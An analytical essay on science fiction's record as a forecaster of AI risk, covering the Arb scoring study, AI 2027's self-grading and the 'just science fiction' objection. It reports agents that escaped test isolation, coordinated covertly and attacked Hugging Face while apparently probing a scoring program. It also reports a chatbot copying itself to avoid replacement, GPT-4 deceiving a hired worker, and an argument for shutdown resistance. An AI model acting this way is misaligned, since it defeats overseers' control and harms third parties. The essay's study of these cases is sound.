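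Bostrom did not measure good-story bias. He introduces it with the word "suppose" and calls research on risk perception "rather messy". But the novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving", and that the same person is seldom good at both. She still values science fiction as "cultural brainstorming", but would leave product development to people such as lawyers, researchers and the public.

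The needs of drama can explain several features of dangerous machines in fiction. A villain with feelings is more interesting than a faulty program, so the machine hates us. The hero needs something to do, so the machine can't win immediately. Someone has to survive, so the machine makes a stupid mistake. None of these needs is a reason to think a real machine would behave this way.

Charles Stross says that much science fiction relies on "magic wand technology", which ignores the laws of physics. He was explaining why little of the genre could serve as a blueprint, but the same problem affects its warnings. Freeman Dyson showed that the swarm in *Prey* could not have chased anyone, but still thought the novel had a true message about irresponsible biology. Dyson's distinction between the novel's message and its physics is reasonable if we want to know whether to be careful, but it doesn't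 help us estimate how likely killer swarms are, because a swarm that can't fly after people isn't a danger.

Stross's test works better on the parts of a story than on the whole. In *The Terminator*, sending the killer back to 1984 requires time travel, but an army could give a computer network too much control over its weapons without breaking any law of physics. A reader who rejects the whole film because of the time machine also dismisses that possibility.

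### How well Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted

Plots are hard to judge as right or wrong, because novelists don't claim that they will happen. One of the few clear cases is Isaac Asimov's short story "Everest", in which he predicted that no one would climb the mountain. According to the British magazine Big Issue, the story came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit, and Asimov denied having any powers of prophecy.

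But in essays and interviews, novelists do say what they expect. In 2022 the research firm Arb scored such predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study because sceptics doubted that anyone could say anything useful about the distant future. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered the term "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up the names, and used them without considering any others.

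Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its staff and contractors searched these for predictions about technology and judged whether each had come true. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from one, for something already generally known, to five, for something no existing trend suggested. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and its percentages leave out ambiguous cases.

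| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Technology only | Difficult only | Difficult, dated and about technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 11 of 15 | 10 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 85 of 167 | 14 of 24 | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 14 of 34 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 1 |

Asimov's correct predictions are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein did badly, especially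 on difficult questions, and some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

Karnofsky concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but not clueless. Leech (2022) similarly writes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Other futurists have had similar results. Karnofsky cites a study in which about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were judged accurate. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between right and wrong, but in those for 2019 the false or weakly false ones outnumbered the others by almost three to one.

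These hit rates are difficult to interpret because their significance depends on how hard the predictions were. Arb's difficulty ratings help, but they are guesses about how obvious something seemed decades ago. Arb lowered its rating for Clarke's satellite prediction from four to three, and Karnofsky disagreed. Counting ambiguous cases as failures also lowers Asimov's rate from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. Asimov's excellent record on the strictest test rests on only six predictions.

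The most important limit of Arb's results for judging novels is that Arb never used the fiction. The results suggest that people who write science fiction can think sensibly about the future when they try to, but they do not show how often the plots come true. It would be surprising if plots did better than essays, since a novelist also has to make a plot exciting. None of Karnofsky's examples is about machines escaping human control, so a good record on phones may not carry over to that subject.

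### AI 2027, a story with dates

A scenario is a story about the future meant as a forecast or a planning aid, so readers can check it in a way they can't check a novel. One of the best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from 2025 through 2027, when its AI systems take over writing software and then improve until they are superintelligent.

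In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific possibilities in detail, even when a particular one is unlikely. He and his colleagues tried to make the AI 2027 scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail. This is a sensible answer to the conjunction fallacy, provided that readers also remember that added detail makes a scenario less likely.

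AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, so a change expected to take a year would take about a year and a half. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, when the prediction was 85%.

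They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, they had written that companies would advertise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as personal assistants but struggle to find many users for them. They wrongly expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and put the real lead at two months at most. A few of the correct predictions were already true when they wrote the scenario, and they admit that one of these was easy.

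The authors graded their own forecasts, which gave them a reason to be lenient, but they chose the harsher of two summaries. Averaging all fifteen measurable predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They also told a reader that one low mark was "arguably" unfair, because their starting estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 had been too high.

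Even so, self-grading leaves a lot of room for judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was only 0.66 times as fast as the line the authors had originally published, which contained an error. They also reported that it was 1.04 times as fast as in one of their models, a comparison an outsider might not have mentioned.

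The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had studied the project's models and expected slower progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". Their earlier disagreement gives this opinion some weight, though they had also worked on forecasts for the project.

The authors have changed their expectations since publication. After their February grading, they calculated that the leap to superintelligence might run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Only later events can show whether the revision was an improvement.

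The grade also covers only the beginning of the story, which deals with ordinary matters such as revenue, test scores and unpopular assistants, before the frightening events. Someone could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about what a superintelligent machine would do.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches OpenBrain's system to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. When its authors graded this prediction in February 2026, they thought it was unclear how well AI systems could hack without human help. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

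METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Finn mentions other cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

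Parts of this incident could appear in a film unchanged. Machines escaped from where people had tried to confine them, cooperated without permission and attacked someone who had nothing to do with the test. Anyone who had dismissed such events as a Hollywood plot would have been wrong.

The agents' motive differed from the usual one in fiction. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, and METR does not describe hatred of people, a demand for freedom or a plan to rule the world. There was no single mind like HAL or Skynet, and some 500 of the agents did not take part. Čapek's robots also act together, but they rise up against their makers, while these agents were still occupied with the test their makers had set.

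The attack has more in common with the boat that went in circles for points, and with "The Monkey's Paw", the tale Wiener used to warn about badly specified goals. So fiction did contain a good match, though not in the stories most people think of when they worry about AI. Anyone watching the agents only for signs of hostility might have seen nothing wrong in messages about a scoring program.

The incident shows that machines can do harm together without resembling Skynet. It doesn't prove that machines will never act like Skynet, because METR's account of the motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and more capable systems might behave differently.

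### Counting the misses

After an incident involving a dangerous machine, it is easy to find a story that predicted it. Suppose that novelists have written 500 stories about dangerous machines, each with ten claims about how such machines would behave. If only 2% of the claims come true by luck, there will be 100 correct predictions. An article about science fiction's foresight would have plenty of examples to draw from and would leave out the other 4,900 claims.

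The same thing can happen with scenarios. In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a description of the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of his collaborators on the AI 2027 scenario, says that "he got it all right", then immediately lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not appear.

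Kokotajlo's record still looks good, and in two of those cases he was wrong because events moved faster than he expected. But people went back to his post because it had done well. To know how far his record generalizes to other scenarios, we would have to collect the other forecasts from 2021, including forgotten ones. Arb's study is more useful here because Karnofsky chose the writers before he knew how they would score.

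### Stories that machines learn from

A real machine might also resemble one in a story because it learned from the story, rather than because the writer had foresight. Dario Amodei has raised this possibility. According to *AI 2027*, a language model learns to play the part of many different authors because this helps it predict what they will write. If so, a model that takes itself to be the AI in a story might continue the story in the usual way. Finn goes further, saying that stories about what AI might be "shape what AI actually becomes". He points out that models adopt different versions of their own identity in response to narrative cues from users. Anthropic trains models on stories about well-behaved assistants, which suggests that the company takes the idea seriously but doesn't show how much of a model's bad behaviour comes from fiction. But four writers for the AI Futures Project,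 including Kokotajlo and Lifland, called a 2025 post "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy". Researchers could test the idea directly by training two models in the same way, except for leaving stories about hostile AI out of one of them, and seeing whether that one behaves better.

If science fiction helped cause the dangers it describes, novelists would be partly responsible for those dangers but would deserve no credit for predicting them. Similarly, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money until the bank does fail, even though the person who started the rumour had discovered nothing about the bank.

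### Taking a possibility from a story

A reader can learn of a possible risk from a story and then look elsewhere for evidence of how likely it is. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* is about a program that fakes its own death. Most of the novel's details are irrelevant to real computers, but the idea that a program might behave better when it can tell people are watching does not depend on those details.

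Engineers can check whether an AI system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. They can give it the same task a thousand times, half with clear signs that it is a test and half without. If it cheats in 2% of the obvious tests and 20% of the others, they have found a real danger, and it no longer matters that a novelist thought of it first. If the rates are the same, they have some reason to worry less about this system, although it might have recognised the disguised tests as well.

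Readers can also test a story by changing it and checking whether the danger remains. If P1 had no wish for power and only wanted to finish a calculation, it might still hide from people who were about to switch it off, so that danger doesn't depend on the program's character. If a danger disappears once the machine no longer hates people, readers need evidence from outside the story that real machines would hate them.

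Leo Szilard got his picture of atomic war from Wells, but he learned that uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction by counting neutrons.

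## The objection that fear of AI is "just science fiction"

People who dismiss a warning about AI as "just science fiction" may mean that the danger is silly because it resembles a film, or that belief in it is unfounded because it came from films. They may also mean that frightening stories distract the public from harm AI is already doing and benefit the companies that tell them. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the others, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

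### A danger that looks like a film

In 2009 AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, asked a panel of experts whether people might lose control of intelligent computers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so it did more than label the idea science fiction. But the quoted statement mentions only futurists and science-fiction authors, although a statistician had made the best-known argument for an intelligence explosion.

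Yampolskiy also collects blunter dismissals, such as "Terminator-like fantasies". He wants to make AI researchers less sceptical, and he compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change, so his survey is not neutral.

A danger's resemblance to a film is very little evidence against it, since there are also films about epidemics and bank robberies. The objection is much stronger if it identifies something unrealistic that films and forecasts share. The journalist Timothy B. Lee does this in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI. He begins with *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has his decisive idea in a bar and races back to his codebreaking machine. Stories usually leave out the months or years of work needed to make an invention function. Lee thinks people who expect AI to become superintelligent within hours or days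 also leave out this work, since training a new version is complicated and slow.

Lee's point counts against predictions that depend on the shortcut. A machine that took three years to overtake its makers could still escape their control, though they would have more time to notice.

Other sceptics say there is no clear path from existing tools to what *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) calls "sci-fi-like horrors". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this may be true, but that safety methods will also take time to develop. The objection also depends on what existing tools can do, so it needs to be reassessed whenever they improve.

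Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek gave the best-known reply to people who find the danger too much like a film. Their article for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), opens by mentioning that the film *Transcendence* is in cinemas. They write that it is tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, but that this could be "our worst mistake in history".

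None of their reasons comes from the film. They argue that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and they cite I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which they say might happen differently than it does in the film. They also say that if an alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would prepare, but hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

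These reasons show that superhuman machines are possible, but not that they are likely, since the laws of physics allow many things that nobody will ever build. The comparison with approaching aliens assumes that such machines are coming, which sceptics about AI dispute. But the four scientists were mainly asking for more research, and even a modest chance of losing control of such machines would be a good reason for that.

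Another reply, made by Eden (2016) in *The Singularity Controversy*, is that critics often attack the plots of films instead of what researchers have proposed. In *The Matrix*, for instance, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Showing that human bodies would be a poor source of electricity refutes only the film. According to Eden, nearly all careful accounts reject the idea that machines would spontaneously turn hostile. The danger they describe is indifferent machines, which could harm us the way a farmer harms mice when he ploughs a field, without having anything against them.

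This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear depends on machines hating us. It doesn't show that machines will be powerful enough to treat us like mice, or that their makers will fail to give them some concern for people.

### Whether to disown *The Terminator*

Several people who worry about AI have tried to separate their concern from *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk because people found the stories ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

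*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022), an anonymous blog post, argues that it is a mistake to deny the resemblance. Skluug admits to having "zero relevant expertise", but the argument is easy to check. People may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These possibilities make a robot uprising a plausible plot, and they are also why researchers worry.

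skluug also points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. HAL likewise turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting him, which he thinks would endanger the mission. In each case, the machine attacks people because they might stop it, which is much closer to the researchers' concern than Piper's description suggests.

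The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) says in *The case for Terminator analogies* that the relevant part of *The Terminator* happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war, and has nothing to do with androids carrying shotguns. He recommends the film as an introduction because most people will never read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits he only skimmed.

In his newsletter, Slow Boring, Yglesias also quotes a BBC article that compares the film's effect on how people see AI to the effect of *Jaws* on how they see sharks. In it, Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook AI Research, says that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". Yglesias takes the annoyance of unworried researchers as good evidence that worried ones should embrace the film. That inference is weak, because a film can annoy experts by misleading people. But the comparison with *Jaws*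 is also weaker than it looks, because sharks do occasionally kill swimmers, so *Jaws* exaggerates a real danger.

Skluug is right about the plot, but the comparison can mislead. In the films, people and machines fight on fairly equal terms. Skluug concedes this and says that anyone who expects superintelligence should describe the danger as worse than *The Terminator*. A viewer who learned from the film that a brave resistance can win may be less worried than the researchers.

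The philosopher Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew a lot of attention at about the time that work on protecting the earth from asteroids got political support, and the films may have helped. But astronomers had already watched a comet hit Jupiter, and the public had seen it in the news, so politicians who supported the work had a reason that didn't depend on either film.

### What a belief's origin can tell us

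An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the fear that robots will take over as an "anthropomorphic conceit borne of endless Hollywood blockbusters". If the writer means that the fear is mistaken *because* it came from Hollywood, the writer is committing the genetic fallacy.

Suppose a woman watches a film about a house fire, becomes convinced that her smoke alarm doesn't work, and finds that its battery is flat. The flat battery is good evidence that she is right, wherever she got the idea.

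Until she checks the battery, though, her conviction isn't evidence, because the film would have made her just as sure if she had put in a new battery that morning. This is the idea behind a stronger objection, which philosophers call a debunking argument. If someone would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is no evidence for it. Her husband therefore learns nothing about the alarm from her conviction. He shouldn't conclude that the alarm works, either, but should go by whatever else he knows, such as when they last changed the battery.

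The same reasoning applies to a worried engineer. Suppose we put the chance that advanced AI will be very dangerous at 10% before we hear anybody's opinion. If an engineer is twice as likely to worry when the danger is real as when it isn't, then learning that she worries should raise our estimate to about 18%. If she would worry either way because of a film she saw at twelve, our estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero, because debunking her opinion only removes the support it seemed to provide.

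Debunking a source matters more when many people rely on it. If three equally reliable engineers each concluded independently that AI is dangerous, their agreement would raise our estimate of that danger from 10% to about 47%. But if two of them worry only because they trust the third, the three opinions count as one, and our estimate should rise only to 18%. If the third got the idea from *The Terminator* and has no other reason for it, our estimate should stay at 10%.

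In an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says that people assume those who make AI must know best, and he thinks much of the public debate rests on this trust. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Ball is dismayed by how little anyone examined where these claims came from. He says the AI industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, from *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* to Skynet.

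Ball's other article on the subject, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts say this. Ball objects that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. If Hubinger can't explain it, a listener who adopts it has only his word for it. However, Ball doesn't show that the number came from a story, and an unexplained estimate may rest on years of research or on very little.

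To debunk a belief, a critic has to show that people would hold it even if it were false. The best attempt to do this, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), is about the public rather than engineers. It lists ways people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Since civilisation is still here, the article concludes that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. If people always expect a catastrophe from the technology of the day, the popularity of fears about AI is very weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

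A list like this could never include a correct prediction of the end of civilisation, because nobody would be left to publish it. The fact that civilisation has survived every prediction on the list is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Palladium also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should evaluate separately.

Debunking arguments also apply to people who aren't worried about AI. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without restrictions, and compares the researchers to tobacco companies that insisted cigarettes were safe. A researcher who would call AI safe regardless of the facts is as unreliable as one who would call it deadly regardless. Even if we discount both opinions, we still have to assess the arguments.

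### Why a machine might avoid being switched off

One argument for worrying about AI is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. It takes four steps:

1. The system has a goal and chooses whatever actions it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. If someone switches it off before it has finished, it will usually achieve less of the goal.
3. It understands that someone might switch it off, and it can do something to prevent this.
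4. So it has a reason to prevent it, unless its goal or its design gives it a stronger reason not to.

Eden credits Steve Omohundro with arguing in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive of AI systems, and adds that the argument makes several assumptions. None of the four steps involves a film or a machine that fears death. Even if someone got the whole argument from HAL, a reader could check each step without having seen *2001*. Tracing the argument to science fiction therefore can't refute it, although the steps may be wrong.

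Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, it will succeed 99% of the time. If it can disable the switch without any risk, it will always succeed, so it has a slight reason to do so. But if people would catch and stop it in 5% of attempts, tampering would reduce its chance of success to 95%, and it should leave the switch alone. If the chance of being switched off were 50% instead, tampering would raise its chance of success from 50% to 95%. A machine's reason to resist shutdown therefore grows stronger as shutdown becomes more likely and resistance becomes easier to get away with.

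The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes the first step of the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, thinks that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive. Mitchell replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. Both were talking to Amanda Gefter, whose essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) appeared in Quanta Magazine and Nautilus.

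People do behave as Mitchell says, but they also care about many things besides coffee, such as keeping their friends, while the robot in the example cares only about coffee. Her reply is therefore strongest if advanced AI systems turn out to have many competing aims, as people do, or no lasting aims at all. Whether they will depends partly on how companies train them, so we can't settle the question with the coffee example or with films.

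Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. A robot told to fetch coffee *unless someone tells it to stop* loses nothing by stopping. This answers the second step well, since obeying the order now counts as success. But the robot might still deliver more coffee by making sure it never hears the order. The designers would have to rule that out too, so "properly designed" may be a hard condition to meet.

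In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry warns that we risk projecting our outlook as evolved creatures onto digital systems. This is a good objection to the claim that a machine must want to live because animals do. It is a weaker objection to the four steps, where staying switched on is only a means to something else.

Observations could support or weaken the argument only if people report them properly. Gefter recounts a July 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, where Hinton described a chatbot that learned its operators were going to replace it and copied itself to another server. He said this showed that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter then read transcripts of such a test from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They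 also gave it an email saying that the company no longer shared that aim and was therefore replacing the chatbot, and explaining how the chatbot might copy itself.

Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in a document published by Anthropic, so he may not have had these transcripts in mind. Her correction still matters, because people had supplied the chatbot's goal, so the test she read about doesn't support the idea that it had an instinct for survival. But the four steps do predict that a system would copy itself to keep pursuing a goal. The test can't show how the same system would behave with an ordinary goal and no instruction to ignore everything else. Researchers could find out by repeating it without that instruction.

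Gefter found a similar omission in a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person online to do it and claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari leaves out that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account on the hiring site and a false name, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. Gefter accepts that the model made up the vision impairment, but she thinks such a program is made to produce plausible excuses. That may explain the lie, but the model still deceived the person it hired.

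### Distraction and advertising

Gefter suspects that companies benefit from these retellings. OpenAI included the puzzle story in a document about GPT-4's safety but did not mention the researchers' prompts and help. She calls the resulting publicity the best advertising money can't buy. Mark O'Connell similarly argues in The Irish Times that investors who hear a product could wipe out humanity may conclude that, in the right hands, it could make them very rich. Like Ted Chiang, he reads the apocalypse as a metaphor for capitalism.

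Ball mainly complains that fear of extinction distracts people from fraud, deepfakes, stolen creative work and the power of the technology companies. In Prospect he quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that if we build regulations around "a future fantasy, we lose sight of where the real power lies". The complaint is older than the current wave of AI. In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard argued that such fear distracted people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance.

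Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere in their warnings, and that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth. Even if a company did spread a warning to raise money, the warning could still be true. The company's motive is a reason to check the claim with someone who has no financial stake in it. A financial interest can also lead people to play down a danger, as it may for Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips.

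Ball is more convincing about responsibility. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". Ball cites Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", meaning that discussion of what a machine might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are doing now.

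Saying that a model "went rogue" may well understate the company's responsibility, but a company's carelessness doesn't make its product safe. If a zoo leaves a cage open, the zoo is to blame, but visitors should still worry about the tiger. Better security would also help prevent both AI escapes and crime, since criminals can exploit the same weaknesses that let a model out.

Ball and Stilgoe offer no measurements of whether fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It might, because journalists and politicians have limited time, but it might also make them pay attention to AI for the first time. The Contrarian itself says the latest alarm is good news in one respect, because more lawmakers are talking seriously about regulation. Someone could test whether the fear diverts attention by comparing how often newspapers and legislatures discussed fraud or deepfakes before and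 after the alarm of September 2026.

### When the label delays concern

The phrase "science fiction" can also distract people from a danger. Axios reports that Huang has warned the Trump administration not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, because overreacting could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge. Those harms may be real, but policymakers can't decide whether to risk them until they know how likely the danger is, which they can't learn from the label. According to TechSpot, even Huang has admitted that it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

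In *Domination*, Butterick describes a US congressman who defended light regulation by saying that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Butterick agrees that a robot army is far-fetched, because a machine could fight people in easier ways than by building metal soldiers. The congressman did not address those other methods.

Researchers may make the same mistake. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that what worried people in his field was "fear-mongering". He said it might put off investors and students, and that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers. Another researcher in the article said that researchers had an obligation to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality. Bengio later became one of the most prominent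 scientists warning about AI. He may have changed his mind simply because the systems improved, so his change of mind isn't evidence that the association with Hollywood had held him back. Bill Joy is a clearer example, because by his own account he had long thought of thinking robots as science fiction.
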